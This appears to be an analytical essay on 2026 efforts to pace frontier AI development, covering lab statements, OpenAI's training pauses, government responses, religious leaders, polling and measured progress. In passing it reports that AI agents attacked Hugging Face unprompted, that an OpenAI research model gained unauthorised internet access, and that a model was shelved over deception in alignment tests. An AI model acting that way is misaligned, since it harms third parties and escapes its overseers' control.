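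In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. Nearly 1,400 employees had signed by late September, according to Christian (2026), in *Experts*. Employees could sign without wanting research to slow down now and without changing their own work.

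Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen his posts.

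Coxon's objection was moral, much like Häggström's complaint about the taxi driver who risks his passengers' lives without asking them. His account of his colleagues was evidence of their beliefs rather than a new finding about a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks from its models.

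A single resignation does little to slow a large company. If the most worried researchers leave, the company could even become less cautious. Coxon's influence came from the attention he attracted, which made it harder for politicians and executives to avoid the subject.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later, though Berkowitz notes that it wasn't necessarily a response to Coxon. His two reasons for slowing down, how much AI had sped up AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, were both based on evidence about AI systems. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

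Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This wouldn't slow research by itself, but it would help outsiders check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

The second step was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law can prevent rivals from making such agreements. The third was to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought the easiest agreement might be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A limit on how fast AI may improve itself would be much harder to negotiate.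 He argued that each country would lose relatively little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to giving so much influence to the head of a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

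Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, but it doesn't weaken his evidence about the agents, which anyone can assess without trusting him.

According to Amodei, the evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. He also outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. The law would set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still opposed stopping or pausing, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

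### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI agreed with Amodei, and in August it also said it would slow development of its Astra model because of concerns about cybersecurity. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. In late September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of the model's results in alignment tests. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waiting for a new Astra model got one perhaps a month late.

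In both of these September decisions, OpenAI cited evidence about a particular system, not a religious belief or a general argument that building AGI is wrong. But evidence of deception stops a release only if the people in charge think they shouldn't release a deceptive model. They might think so because they care about the public, or because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Years of moral criticism may have strengthened either motive, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

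OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. The company is best placed to know, but it also benefits from appearing careful.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is a strong moral commitment. If they keep to it, no commercial benefit could justify launching a superintelligence that people couldn't control.

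Any such limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a far more capable system.

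The two companies now agree more on the need for limits than on how to measure what they would limit. As of 5 December, the proposal had not slowed anyone's research.

### Governments and guardrails

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes how world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in late September. A UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", citing the attack on Hugging Face. The same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing". Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council.

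Aguirre welcomed all this but wanted laws. He asked every country to license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Of these measures, the last would probably give Finland and Norway the most influence, because neither has a leading AI company to restrain. Unlike a declaration, being shut out of many countries' markets at once could cost a company a good deal of revenue.

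The US government has far more direct power over these companies, but President Trump resisted using it. On 13 September he said that "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that wouldn't happen, and the next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He told the UN on 22 September that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". Silverman (2026) reported in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* that Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

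Trump then softened his tone. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

His position may have changed less than these remarks suggest. Even on 13 September, when he complained about negative forces, he said "We could put guardrails". His main reason for resisting a slowdown also stayed the same. He wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", which is the usual argument for racing.

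In August his administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release, though companies and observers knew little about how it would work. It also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord recommended outside evaluators like Anthropic's. The hotline and the evaluators could make a later slowdown easier to arrange, but none of these measures required a company to slow down. The Straits Times mentions attempts in Congress to suspend AI progress until there is federal oversight. In November Amodei was still outlining what a federal law on frontier AI might contain.

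### How churches entered the debate

Religious leaders have influenced this debate mostly by joining existing secular campaigns. Moore and Kim signed a secular institute's statement. Pope Leo's encyclical had a more distinctively religious basis, but it called for slower adoption of AI, not a halt to research.

In late October 2026 Leo said that AI must be "disarmed". He encouraged governments meeting in Geneva the following month to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Silverman also quotes him as saying that people have a responsibility to change AI and "when necessary, reject its applications". Leo valued a reliable system above a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control.

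Leo's preference for reliability bears more directly on research than a ban on weapons would. A laboratory that shared it would spend more time making existing models dependable and less making the next one stronger. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories to do something similar during the pause.

Some Catholics who work on AI supported the industry's call for a slower pace. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs the company behind a Catholic question-answering system, told Christian that the warnings were "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, a member of the Vatican's working group on AI ethics, thought people should respect the judgment of those closest to the technology. Neither remark depends on theology. Believers who rely on expert opinion, as Green did here, are likely to become less worried if the experts do.

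Churches may still matter a great deal politically. Evangelicals are an important part of Trump's support, and Moore has advised him in the past. Politicians can dismiss a technology company's warning as self-interested more easily than a bishop's. But when companies slowed down in 2026, they gave technical reasons, so crediting the churches with any particular pause would be guesswork.

### What the public wants

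Three American polls are often relevant to claims that the public wants a slowdown. The first accompanied the 2025 statement on superintelligence. The second is a Quinnipiac poll that Our World in Data compared with four other surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The third is from the polling centre AP-NORC, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

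| Poll | Date | What Americans said |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported unregulated development. |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. |

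Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said, based on the first poll, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that. Only 5% supported unregulated development, but the other 95% would include anyone who had no opinion or who wanted companies to race under sensible safety rules.

The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are very concerned with people who are only somewhat concerned, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a danger and still think it isn't worth doing much about. The AP-NORC result is the most direct evidence on pace, and it included majorities of both main parties. But "too fast" could refer to chatbots in schools as easily as to frontier research. None of the three results shows what people would give up for a slower pace, such as earlier treatment for a disease.

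These polls make it hard for companies to claim that the American public has agreed to the present pace, but they don't show agreement on any particular alternative. The totals also aren't broken down by religion, so they can't show whether religious people are more worried than others.

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If public pressure slowed companies in the more nervous countries, it might do little to slow their competitors elsewhere.

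### Whether research slowed

Public models were still improving very quickly in November 2026. METR measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported a figure of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, noted in November 2026 that Google DeepMind had just released its fourth model in seven weeks.

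Objections may still have had an effect, since progress might have been even faster without them. If OpenAI's eleven-day pause had stopped progress at every company, and task length doubled every 3.6 months, models would have managed tasks of 25 hours instead of 27, or about 7% less. These measurements are too uncertain to reveal such a small difference. A six-month halt would be much easier to see, because at the same rate it would leave models able to do tasks only about a third as long as they otherwise could.

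Economists who studied the American limits on stem-cell funding could compare stem-cell research with research on RNA interference, which the policy didn't affect. AI research has no such comparison group, because the leading laboratories compete with each other and heard the same warnings. If OpenAI slowed down, for example, Google might speed up to take advantage, or slow down out of the same concern.

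One way to look for a larger effect is to ask whether objections have deprived researchers of anything they need. In May 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller predicted that they would:

1. AI will take people's jobs, and other people will use it for violence and for disturbing kinds of pornography.
2. People treat harmful things as evil, and shun anyone connected with them.
3. A strong enough backlash will therefore drive away AI companies' researchers, investors and suppliers, and make strict laws possible.
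4. AGI will then be much less likely to arrive by 2043.

Miller thought this kind of stigma could be more powerful than regulation. He expected spouses to divorce AI researchers and landlords to refuse to rent to them. One of his examples was human cloning, which governments banned fairly easily once people found it repugnant. He was unsure whether a backlash could spread worldwide. A critic replied that, by the same reasoning, video games and the internet would have been banned, and that AI offers companies far larger profits than cloning did.

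Miller was right that many people would turn against AI. The polls don't show how many of them regard AI researchers as evil, but the researchers don't seem to have become outcasts. Coxon left, but most of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could continue their work. The attack on Hugging Face also differed from the violence Miller had in mind. He expected people to turn AI systems against others, but nobody had told these agents to attack.

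Investors haven't abandoned the industry either. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. According to ABC News, OpenAI said it was postponing its own share sale while it continued its safety work, but that was the company's choice, not a sign that investors had lost interest. Berkowitz points out that one supplier, Musk, rents Anthropic a large amount of data-centre capacity even though he agrees with Amodei that AI should slow down.

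The forecast runs until 2043, so a stronger backlash could still come, but it would have to come before AGI to have the effect Miller expected.

Moral concern may even have sped up research. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic partly to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals would copy its safety practices. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety, and that even Anthropic's own safety standards are woefully inadequate.

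Nobody knows how fast those rivals would have advanced without Anthropic. If its founders had refused to work on frontier models, as Coxon now does, OpenAI would have had one fewer strong competitor. It might also have had less reason to give outside evaluators access.
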